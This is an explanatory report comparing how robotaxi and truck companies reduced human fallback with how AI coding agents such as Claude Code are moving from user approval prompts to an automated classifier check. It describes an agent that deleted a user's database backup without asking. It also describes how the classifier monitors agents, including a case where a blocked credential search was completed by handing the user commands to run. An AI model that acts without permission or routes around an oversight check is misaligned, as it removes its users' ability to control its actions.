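# Does removing human backup from robots set a precedent for removing human approval from AI agents?

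## What is being compared, and in what sense could one be a precedent for the other?

Robots that work around people usually have a *human fallback*, a general term for someone who can take over from, correct or advise a robot when its own control is not enough. In a self-driving taxi, or robotaxi, this may be a *safety driver*, who sits in the vehicle, watches the automation and has to step in without waiting for a request, or it may be someone in a distant office. If the distant person steers, this is *remote driving*, also called teleoperation. If they only answer a question from the vehicle or approve its plan, it is *remote assistance*. SAE (2021), the engineering society behind the widely cited levels of driving automation, added remote assistance and remote driving to its standard as separate terms.

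A *software agent* is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, using tools or acting in someone's accounts. Its usual counterpart to human fallback is the *approval step*, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action, shown on screen as a permission prompt. Makers of robotaxis, driverless trucks and humanoid robots present human fallback as a stage on the way to full autonomy, and makers of software agents increasingly treat user approval the same way.

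### Two requests for permission

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above normal from about 5 pm that evening and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Just before 6 pm the company suspended its rides.

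Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up a project, which involves deleting some old files. In Manual mode, the program stops before most commands of this kind and shows the command with the question "Do you want to proceed?" Anthropic's documentation lists choices that can include yes, yes with no further questions about similar commands, and no. Some prompts also let the user approve the command and switch to *auto mode*, in which an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether most actions may run. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, is stricter about deletion. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the user must select "Allow" before Claude can permanently delete files, even in the mode called "Skip all approvals".

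The person who says yes to a Waymo vehicle is a paid remote worker, whereas the person who answers an AI agent's permission prompt is normally the customer. About 70 remote workers are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and they must hold a driver's licence and pass drug tests. Nobody has trained or screened the customer, and Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf.

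### Who has to notice the problem

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the usual argument over whether a remote worker is a "driver" or an "assistant" is about the wrong question. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman sorts people by the job they do into six roles, each of which someone can fill on site or remotely. Koopman writes about physical machines, but the right-hand column below extends the roles to software.

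| Role | What the person does | With a robotaxi | With a software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | Keeps continuous control of at least one part of the task | Steers, from the seat or remotely | Writes the code while the agent suggests completions |
| Supervise | Watches, and intervenes unprompted | Safety driver | User who follows the session and halts it |
| Decide and approve | Answers a specific request from the machine | Confirms the colour of a traffic light | User at a permission prompt |
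| Respond | Sorts out an incident the machine cannot handle | Frees a stuck car, deals with police after a crash | Engineer who restores lost files |
| Stand by | Stays available to take up another role | Pool of remote staff between calls | User on call during a long task |
| Maintain | Keeps the equipment fit for use | Charges, cleans, repairs, calibrates | Administrator who updates tools and permission rules |

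Koopman distinguishes a supervisor from a decider by who has to notice that something is wrong. A safety driver is a supervisor, who must see the danger and brake even if the automation gives no warning. An approval step gives the human the decide-and-approve role, in which the machine must detect when it needs help. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described its remote specialists to Senator Edward Markey in the same way, saying that they do not operate the truck but supply context when the truck sends a trigger.

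The difference matters because supervision fails when attention lapses, while an approval step can fail in two ways. People may click yes without reading, or the request may never come, however careful the user is. Two complaints on the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, show how the second failure happens. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation*, a staff member confirmed that deletions outside the project folder skipped a protection setting that the tool did check before writing files. This was an ordinary bug and was later fixed. The case in *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation* is harder to patch. The user had asked whether any changes were unneeded and "can be deleted now", and the agent took the question as permission and removed a 16 MB database backup. These are single reports and don't show how often this happens.

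Koopman's scheme also bears on blame. The robotaxi industry holds that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety, and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) stresses that the car weighs the worker's input and stays in control throughout. Koopman replies that if the worker's answer changes what the car does, the worker had a part in the outcome, and if it changes nothing, there was no point in asking. This seems right, though it does not settle how much blame a worker should bear for a bad answer to a badly framed question. Koopman grants that some operating arrangements make human error inevitable.

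Separating the two roles makes the comparison in this report's title look less direct. Robotaxi companies removed the supervisor but kept the decider, whereas coding agents are losing the decider first. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that this default had changed. The user is often left to supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often when something looks odd. Anthropic likewise advises Cowork users to watch for unexpected patterns because they cannot expect to check every command. This is close to a safety driver's job, except that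 the user doesn't have to be present, since a scheduled Cowork task can run while their computer is off.

On this reading, the robot equivalent of dropping approval steps would be dropping remote assistance, which has not happened. Waymo expects its cars to need less help as they improve but keeps a human available at the press of a button, and Koopman expects remote decisions to remain a normal part of robotaxi work for the foreseeable future. A fair objection is that a robotaxi requests help only when its software is unsure, whereas Manual mode requests approval before most commands, however confident the agent is. A car that requested permission for every lane change would be a better match for Manual mode, and nobody would call it a setback for safety if its makers limited those requests to hard cases. Whether auto mode is a similar change depends on how well its automated check identifies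 the hard cases.

### Levels for agents and levels for cars

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a scale for software, with five levels defined by the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with the same agent, using the same model and tools, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and calls on the agent for a search query or a summary. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives opinions and directions while the agent does most of the planning and work, and who may have no way to take control. At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked, needs a password or is about to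 do something consequential. Levels 3 and 4 are closer than they sound. For example, a Level 3 agent might ask how the user wants a report formatted, while a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks for approval. At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

The driving levels, which run from 0 to 5, also describe who is supposed to do what. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a user who approves everything unread is still an approver, and neither scale measures whether the human does the job.

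The two scales differ in what moves a system up a level. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, note that the driving levels depend on how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving tasks and what the fallback is. Feng and colleagues hold the agent's abilities and surroundings fixed and vary only the user's role, because they want to show that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, makes this decision an explicit setting for human input, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". When Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built on AutoGen, they placed seven in the category where agents never consult the user. If Feng and colleagues are right, growing capability does not by itself end human approval, and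 someone has to decide to remove it.

The level numbers don't match either. At SAE's Level 3, according to the table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the person must take over the driving when asked to intervene. Feng's Level 3 user, the consultant, may not be able to take over. At Level 4, SAE's system performs the whole driving task, while Feng's agent still stops for the user's approval. Koopman says that SAE levels have very little to do with how people are involved, since vehicles sold as Level 4 have used test drivers, remote advisers and rescue crews. Feng's observer, at the highest level of agent autonomy, has much the same controls as Koopman's remote supervisor, who may have only a big red stop button, but the supervisor has a duty to watch.

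### Where a machine may work alone, and how it stops

An *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions or tasks for which a system has approval to work without a human. SAE's term is operational design domain, which refers to "the specific conditions under which" a system is designed to function, as quoted in ACT Research's *What is Operational Design Domain*. For a robotaxi, that might be certain streets in certain weather. For a software agent, the closest equivalent is a limit on what it can access, such as a project folder, a list of trusted websites, or a sealed-off container that keeps the agent's code away from the rest of the machine. These limits are easy to set and to change, and a single new tool can suddenly change what an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposal for *autonomy certificates*. An outside body would set the highest level of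 autonomy at which a given agent may operate in a given environment, and a change to the agent's tools or environment would require a new application.

A *safe stop* is the state a robot enters when it cannot continue, such as being parked at the roadside. Engineers call it a minimal risk condition, a term the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised as ambiguous. The San Francisco blackout shows one reason to use the term carefully. Stopping was the cautious choice for each car facing a dark signal, but the cars that waited for replies obstructed the street. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that day, from all causes including ordinary traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

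To stop safely, a software agent must make both the action it is about to take and the work it has already done safe. This makes halting harder than it looks, even though a paused program doesn't block an intersection as a stopped vehicle can.

Systems differ in what they do with a pending action when no human replies. Waymo's cars wait for a reply. AutoGen's "always" setting can let an agent continue after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic answer. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code in auto mode attempts certain dangerous deletions, such as wiping a home directory, its terminal prompt runs a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the program refuses the command and the agent continues with other work. A car in traffic can rarely refuse one action and carry on with the rest of its task.

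Work the agent has already done is harder to deal with. Claude Code can rewind edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but Anthropic warns that rewinding does not undo changes made by shell commands. Sent messages and completed purchases are also hard to take back. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. A safe stop would therefore require developers to set up the task beforehand in steps that the agent can reverse or complete. Feng and colleagues list what happens after someone presses the off switch as an open question.

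### Three meanings of "precedent"

The later sections test three different claims that the word "precedent" can carry.

One sense of precedent is a forecast that software companies will withdraw approval steps, as robot companies withdrew their safety drivers. Robotics would then be a *leading indicator*, a development in one field that tends to precede a development in another and so helps predict it. The forecast is about what companies will do, whether or not they should. It requires that both industries face similar pressures and that robots go first. It is already somewhat doubtful that robots are going first, since Claude Code now starts ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode while Waymo still staffs its remote assistance desks.

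A precedent can also be a standard of evidence to copy. Developers of autonomous vehicles may have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feng and colleagues model their "autonomy case" on the same idea. The developer would have to demonstrate that an agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. Some of the statistics also carry over. By the *rule of three*, if no failure occurs in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 deletions without an error would support a claim of less than one bad deletion in 1,000. Such methods could be worth borrowing even if the forecast is wrong and software companies do not remove the human as robot companies did. Software companies could also remove the human without comparable proof.

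"Precedent" can also refer to an argument in law and politics. A *human-in-the-loop requirement* is a rule, set by law, contract or product default, that a person must take part in a system's decisions. Opponents of such a rule for software can point to cars with nobody at the wheel and ask why an agent that sorts files should face a stricter one, while its defenders can point to the remote staff who support those cars. Both sides can use scales of autonomy to describe their positions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely operated undersea machines, and cites the SAE levels as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. It then uses Feng's five levels to help sort companies' agents into risk tiers, with the approver's level in the middle. Koopman wants states and cities to keep the power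 to regulate every human role, whatever SAE level a manufacturer claims. But a legislator may accept the comparison with driverless cars without asking whether the person removed from them supervised the system or made its decisions.

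## What happened to the humans when robots began to work alone?

Companies have removed safety drivers from the driverless vehicles that now carry passengers and freight, and most say that nobody in a remote office took over the job of watching for trouble. People still respond to the vehicles' requests for guidance and retrieve vehicles that get stuck.

### Remote staff at seven companies

Much of the public information about the people who stayed comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven have such staff, though Motional prefers another name for the job. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day and night shifts to cover trucks that run around the clock. The companies' letters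 differ mainly in how much the remote staff can do.

| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does without them |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
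| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state if the connection fails completely |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Finds a place to pull over if the connection fails |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |

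Tesla is the exception, since its remote staff can drive the vehicles. Waymo told Markey that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. May Mobility's arrangement looks much like the permission rules of a coding agent. The vehicle has a set of pre-approved driving behaviours, and a person steps in when it proposes something that may fall outside that set. All seven companies say that their vehicles would reject a dangerous suggestion, but a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

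Markey also asked how often vehicles call on these people, and in what share of cases the human's input changes the vehicle's plan. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to say how often vehicles call on them. Waymo replied that the figures were trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that it would not put them in a letter that might become public. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies don't count in a standard way.

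The information the companies did provide is hard to use. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile have fallen materially, but gave no figure. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but that share would also have fallen this far if remote interactions for other reasons had risen enough.

Markey's office treats frequent help as evidence against the companies' claims of autonomy, but the rate of requests alone would be a poor measure of safety. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that counting requests is harmful if it pressures a company to reduce them, because a car that fails to ask for help may do something dangerous. Markey also wanted a figure for how often humans changed the vehicle's plan, which would be more useful. If they almost never did, a company could stop asking them and lose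 little, unless the few changes were the ones that prevented a crash. None of the seven letters includes that figure either.

### Waymo's pool of assistants

Waymo runs its public service with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo's letter to Markey gives both numbers but lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Company representatives also declined to state the ratio at a San Francisco hearing in March, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One for every 43 cars is a rough estimate, because some cars are always parked or charging and the 70 do not include mechanics, depot staff, rider support or the crews that retrieve stranded cars.

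About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. The American half includes an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing. Assistants take requests from the whole fleet rather than following particular cars. Each request goes to an available person certified for that kind of question, who answers within seconds. Some requests come from cars that could confidently proceed without an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers.

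Most of these requests, then, do not hold anything up, because the robot keeps working while it waits for an answer. But in December 2025, some cars that sent requests at dark traffic lights stood still until they had an answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

Traffic lights began to fail around noon on 20 December, and for about five hours Waymo's cars coped. Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 pm, however, the cars requested confirmation faster than the assistants could respond.

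A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants are free and each answer takes 20 seconds. Together they can clear 60 requests a minute. If 75 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait five minutes. Waymo has not published how many requests it received that evening or how many people were answering them.

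The shortage of human attention extended beyond the people who answered the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also submitted on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm, met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

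SFMTA traced 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It says its records cannot properly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that they miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its rides. Suspending rides prevents new journeys, but cars already on the street still have to leave it.

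Accounts of the scale differ. The SFCTA writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse cars with stops. Waymo counted 1,593 stops, just under two for each of the 829 cars. In at least 63 cases someone had to go and move the car. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. At a conference on 9 January, its representative told regulators only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the count three weeks later.

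Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' own software. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, speculated about a more specific cause. He observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry often lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many for the staff. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In a jam like that, answering the car at the back doesn't help until the car at the front has moved, so the order of the answers matters as well as their speed. Waymo later confirmed the backlog but did not explain how the queue worked.

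Smith also argues that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits, where a human driver would not, SAE's Level 3 may describe it better than Level 4. On that view, removing the driver had not made the car fully independent of humans, at least at a dark junction.

Waymo called the evening a novel challenge. That is fair for the number of dark signals, but less so for the hotline. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

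### How Waymo relaxed the check

Waymo's main change to its cars was to make them request confirmation less often, although it could have hired more assistants instead. It explained that it had introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also promised better training for hotline staff and a system for putting urgent problems first, and it set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals.

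Waymo built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have that context when they reach a dark traffic signal. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that cars at dark lights in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

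Of the robot cases so far, this one most resembles the history of a permission prompt. The car had already chosen its next action and could usually carry it out without help, but it waited for a person to approve it. Waymo added the check when it had less experience with the software, and relaxed it when the people answering requests could no longer keep up. A software company faces similar pressure when its users are tired of prompts, but Waymo's approvers were its own workers, so it could have paid for more of them.

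A blackout notice covers every dark junction in a region, so one decision now replaces hundreds of separate answers from human assistants. Someone who tells a coding agent not to ask again about similar commands makes much the same trade-off. It saves a great deal of time, but a mistake also spreads further. If the notice were wrong or out of date, every car in the region would use the same false information, whereas a wrong answer from one assistant affects one car.

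Dropping the human check may have been safe, since Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions and now have information they previously lacked. But Waymo has not said how often an assistant looked at a dark junction and told the car to wait, and only its engineers are in a position to know. If that hardly ever happened, the check mostly caused delay, but if it happened a few times in a hundred, the company removed something useful.

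Waymo later had other kinds of trouble in San Francisco. On 4 July 2026 dozens of its cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). These events don't test the change to dark signals, but they suggest that a fix for one unusual situation may not help much with the next, and that people will still have to collect some of the cars.

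### Tesla in Austin

Tesla removed the person from the car more gradually, and much of the evidence comes from outside the company. When its Austin service opened in June 2025, each car had a monitor in a front seat who could intervene. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that the first passenger rides without monitors began on 22 January 2026, in only "a few" of the cars. For the next seven months, Austin had rides both with and without monitors.

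The monitors seem to have gone by the second half of August. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* describes data from Robotaxi Tracker, which collects reports from riders. All 170 rides it logged over two weeks, in 54 cars, had no monitor on board. The tracker covers only rides that people recorded, and its creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. Still, riders' posts elsewhere support the result, and Tesla publishes no fleet data to use instead.

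Tesla's total mileage without a monitor also rose quickly. The company announced on 3 September that it had passed one million miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The cars had therefore driven well over half of those miles in the six weeks or so before the announcement.

In these reports, "unsupervised" means that no monitor sits in the car. As The Next Web points out, there is still a remote operator. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff answer queued requests and do not connect to cars at will, so by Tesla's account they do not replace the monitor's constant watch. Once connected, they have more power than their counterparts at the other six companies. If other measures have failed, they can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting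 for someone to arrive.

The low speed limit makes sense because remote driving involves a communication delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and more than five at 40 mph. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is. Such a lag matters far less when a worker is only approving a plan for a stopped car, which may be one reason the other companies have limited their remote workers to giving advice.

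In August, a passenger filmed a Tesla with no human monitor on board as it crept up to a row of plastic posts, backed away, tried again and drove through them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a remote worker approved the manoeuvre or the car did it alone. Tesla has not said how often its staff intervene or how many cars each of them covers.

Tesla's next vehicle, the Cybercab, will take the change further. It is a purpose-built taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and its first riders, in August, were Tesla's own employees. If something goes wrong, Tesla can't easily put a monitor back in the driver's seat, as a company can with a normal car, and a firefighter who needs to move a Cybercab won't be able to drive it. Tesla will presumably have to rely more on remote driving and tow trucks.

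### Nuro removes a driver, and Aurora puts an observer back

Nuro supplies the driving software for a robotaxi service that it is developing with the carmaker Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber. On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that they had begun tests in the San Francisco Bay Area with an empty driver's seat. Employees will be the first passengers, and the public should follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). In January the companies had hoped to carry customers before the end of 2026. Safety operators were still behind the wheel in Houston. Nuro is therefore removing safety operators from one operating domain at a time, and it keeps remote assistants whether or not an operator is in the car.

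GeekRadar also points out that safety drivers can tell passengers why a car has stopped for no obvious reason, a task that has little to do with safety. A screen in Lucid's cars will take over some of this work by showing the reason, for example that the car is waiting for pedestrians. Uber will also offer a button for contacting support, which shifts some of the work to another remote worker.

Aurora put people back in its driverless trucks for a time. It launched its driverless service between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025, and less than three weeks later it announced that an observer would sit in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because of certain prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora's chief executive wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the company was confident it did not need the observer for safety. Its safety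 case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and the trucks had driven more than 6,000 miles without a driver.

Urmson says that the observer would not operate the truck, which would still pull over by itself if necessary. By that description, the observer was neither a safety driver nor someone who approves decisions. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* adds that observers had already been riding in the back on trips where Aurora expected bad weather. If the truck pulled over, the observer could switch it to manual and finish the trip. This is Koopman's standby role, and on paper it stayed the same when the observer moved closer to the controls.

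The episode shows that a developer's confidence in its own safety case may not be enough to remove the human. The trucks are Peterbilts, a PACCAR brand, and the manufacturer had its own reasons to be careful. The Peterbilt logo was missing or covered in Aurora's launch photographs. Volvo, Aurora's other truck-making partner, told Axios that it would remove the safety driver only after evaluating all the factors for itself. A software agent also usually runs on somebody else's systems, and their owner could insist on a human whom the agent's developer considers unnecessary.

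Aurora has expanded since then. In February 2026 Interiano wrote to Markey that Aurora ran driverless trucks day and night, with remote specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania. The letter does not mention an observer, but this doesn't establish that the cabs were empty, because Aurora also called its trucks driverless in May 2025, on the day it put a person behind the wheel. By May 2026 Aurora's newsroom listed a new route to Oklahoma City with Volvo and a carrier's plan to build up a fleet of 500 trucks.

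### Humanoid and delivery robots

Humanoid robots are different because a human has often been operating them. When 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it said owners could schedule sessions in which a 1X employee would remotely guide the robot through a chore it did not yet know. The sessions would also provide training data. Tesla's Optimus robots relied on remote human help while mingling with guests at a company event in October 2024.

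A safety driver leaves a robotaxi after the car has been driving itself for years. A remote worker who folds laundry by controlling a home robot can leave only when the robot has learned to fold laundry, and the next chore may need the worker again. NEO also reverses the usual approval arrangement, because the human worker needs the owner's permission to see into the home and act there.

A household robot's tasks are more like a software agent's than driving is. Driving is one task under many conditions, and a company can limit it to certain streets and weather. Requests to tidy the kitchen or sort out someone's accounts have less clear limits. It is also harder to measure how often a household robot needs human help. Remote interventions per mile would be a meaningful number for a robotaxi, but a household robot would need a separate figure for each kind of chore, because a good average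 could hide a chore that it nearly always gets wrong.

Small delivery robots went through an earlier version of the same change. When Coco started in Los Angeles, for example, remote workers steered its robots along the pavement. The company later automated more of the driving.

### Fewer people per machine

For vehicles, "fewer people per machine" describes the pattern better than removal or relocation. By Waymo's figures, 70 remote assistants are on duty around the clock, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet drives about four million miles in that time, so each hour of remote assistance supports about 340 miles. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, a human driver would need 17 hours to cover that distance. The reduction in labor across the whole company is smaller, because the cars also need cleaners, mechanics and retrieval crews.

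Human roles changed in different ways. If the companies' descriptions are right, continuous watching has largely ended in vehicles with an empty driver's seat. Decisions about odd situations moved from the vehicle to an office, where one person can serve many vehicles. Some of the rescue work moved outside the companies, so a count of a company's own staff per vehicle leaves it out. Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the operation of automated vehicles. At the March hearing, both the city and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

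Koopman thinks companies are competing to get human attention "low enough to become economically viable", and will not eliminate it in this decade or probably the next. Koopman argues that unusual situations never quite run out, and that a car that handles one safely may still end up stranded. AI is improving quickly, so such a long-range forecast deserves some doubt. Motional, for example, feeds its staff's decisions back into training so that the cars need less help. But the companies' own plans do not contradict Koopman so far. Waymo told Markey that it will maintain remote assistance in several countries as it expands, and Tesla said that it will continue to build up its own.

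A larger fleet can also manage with fewer assistants per car, even if each car needs help just as often. Suppose cars request help at random and independently, and 50 assistants are busy on average. The number needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about seven, the square root of 50, so a staff of 70 would nearly always be enough. With ten times as many requests, the average rises to 500 but the standard deviation rises only to about 22, so a staff of around 565, rather than 700, would be enough just as often.

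This calculation fails when the requests are not independent. In a power cut, hundreds of cars meet the same problem within the same hour, and a company that has trimmed its spare staff will be the first to build up a queue. Koopman wants companies to be able to bring in extra people quickly, and adds that the more readily cars ask for help out of caution, the more people this will take. Keeping those people in reserve would be expensive, since most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Making the cars ask less is cheaper, and a company that does so after a backlog can describe it as a software improvement. It may well be one, but the change would save the company money even if the human answers were still useful.

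## How are approval steps on software agents being withdrawn?

Waymo reduced how often its cars request human help with one kind of junction. Anthropic went much further with Claude Code, which at first required the user's approval before every file edit and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Within six months of launching auto mode, the company had made a second AI model, rather than the user, the usual approver on every subscription plan.

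### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The announcement called the existing prompts a safe default but said they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Users had to switch auto mode on, and Anthropic recommended using it only in isolated environments.

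For several months it was available only as an option. In May Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan for individuals, and in a June release digest the company offered it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services (Anthropic, 2026). In July the company renamed the mode that asks for approval from "default" to "Manual" (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). On 14 August Manual stopped being the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*.

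Anthropic delayed the change for its Enterprise and cloud customers so that their administrators could review it, and planned to switch them within about a month. It has now done so for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor, start in auto mode "on every plan and provider". *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial, dates the change to an update of 25 September. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

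Anthropic's other apps are at an earlier stage. In September the company merged Cowork with its ordinary chat, and its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* told users they would keep the final say. Vonk's *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (2026) reports that users could choose Auto or Manual for each conversation and that Manual was the default. About six weeks later Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them, but the notice gave no date.

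Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, objects to how quietly this happened. A team that installed updates and never touched its settings may have loosened its oversight without anyone deciding to. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead and the program displays a notice when the new default first applies. But in a terminal that notice appears only once, and the developer who sees it may not be the person responsible for the company's security. Restoring human approval is much easier than restoring human backup was for Aurora, which had to find an observer for each truck. An administrator can restore Manual mode for a whole organisation with one setting.

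### What happens to an action

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or the organisation has written. A rule can allow a type of command, forbid it or make Claude Code ask for approval every time. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except in a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the automated check, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

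| What Claude is about to do | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project folder | Asks the user | Goes ahead |
| Install a software package that the project already lists | Asks the user | Goes to the check, which normally allows it |
| Release a new version to customers | Asks the user | Goes to the check, which normally blocks it |
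| Merge code that no human has approved | Asks the user | Goes to the check, which normally blocks it |
| Run a command that the user has marked "always ask" | Asks the user | Asks the user |

The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic leaves out Claude's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier towards approval. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action.

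timwei describes what this is like for a user. Late one night Claude failed to upload an article to GitHub, a site for storing code, and wanted to look through the login details saved on the computer to find out why. The check blocked the search and labelled it "Credential Exploration". Claude then gave timwei two commands to run by hand, and the upload worked. timwei had been using auto mode every day and realised that they could hardly say what it was blocking.

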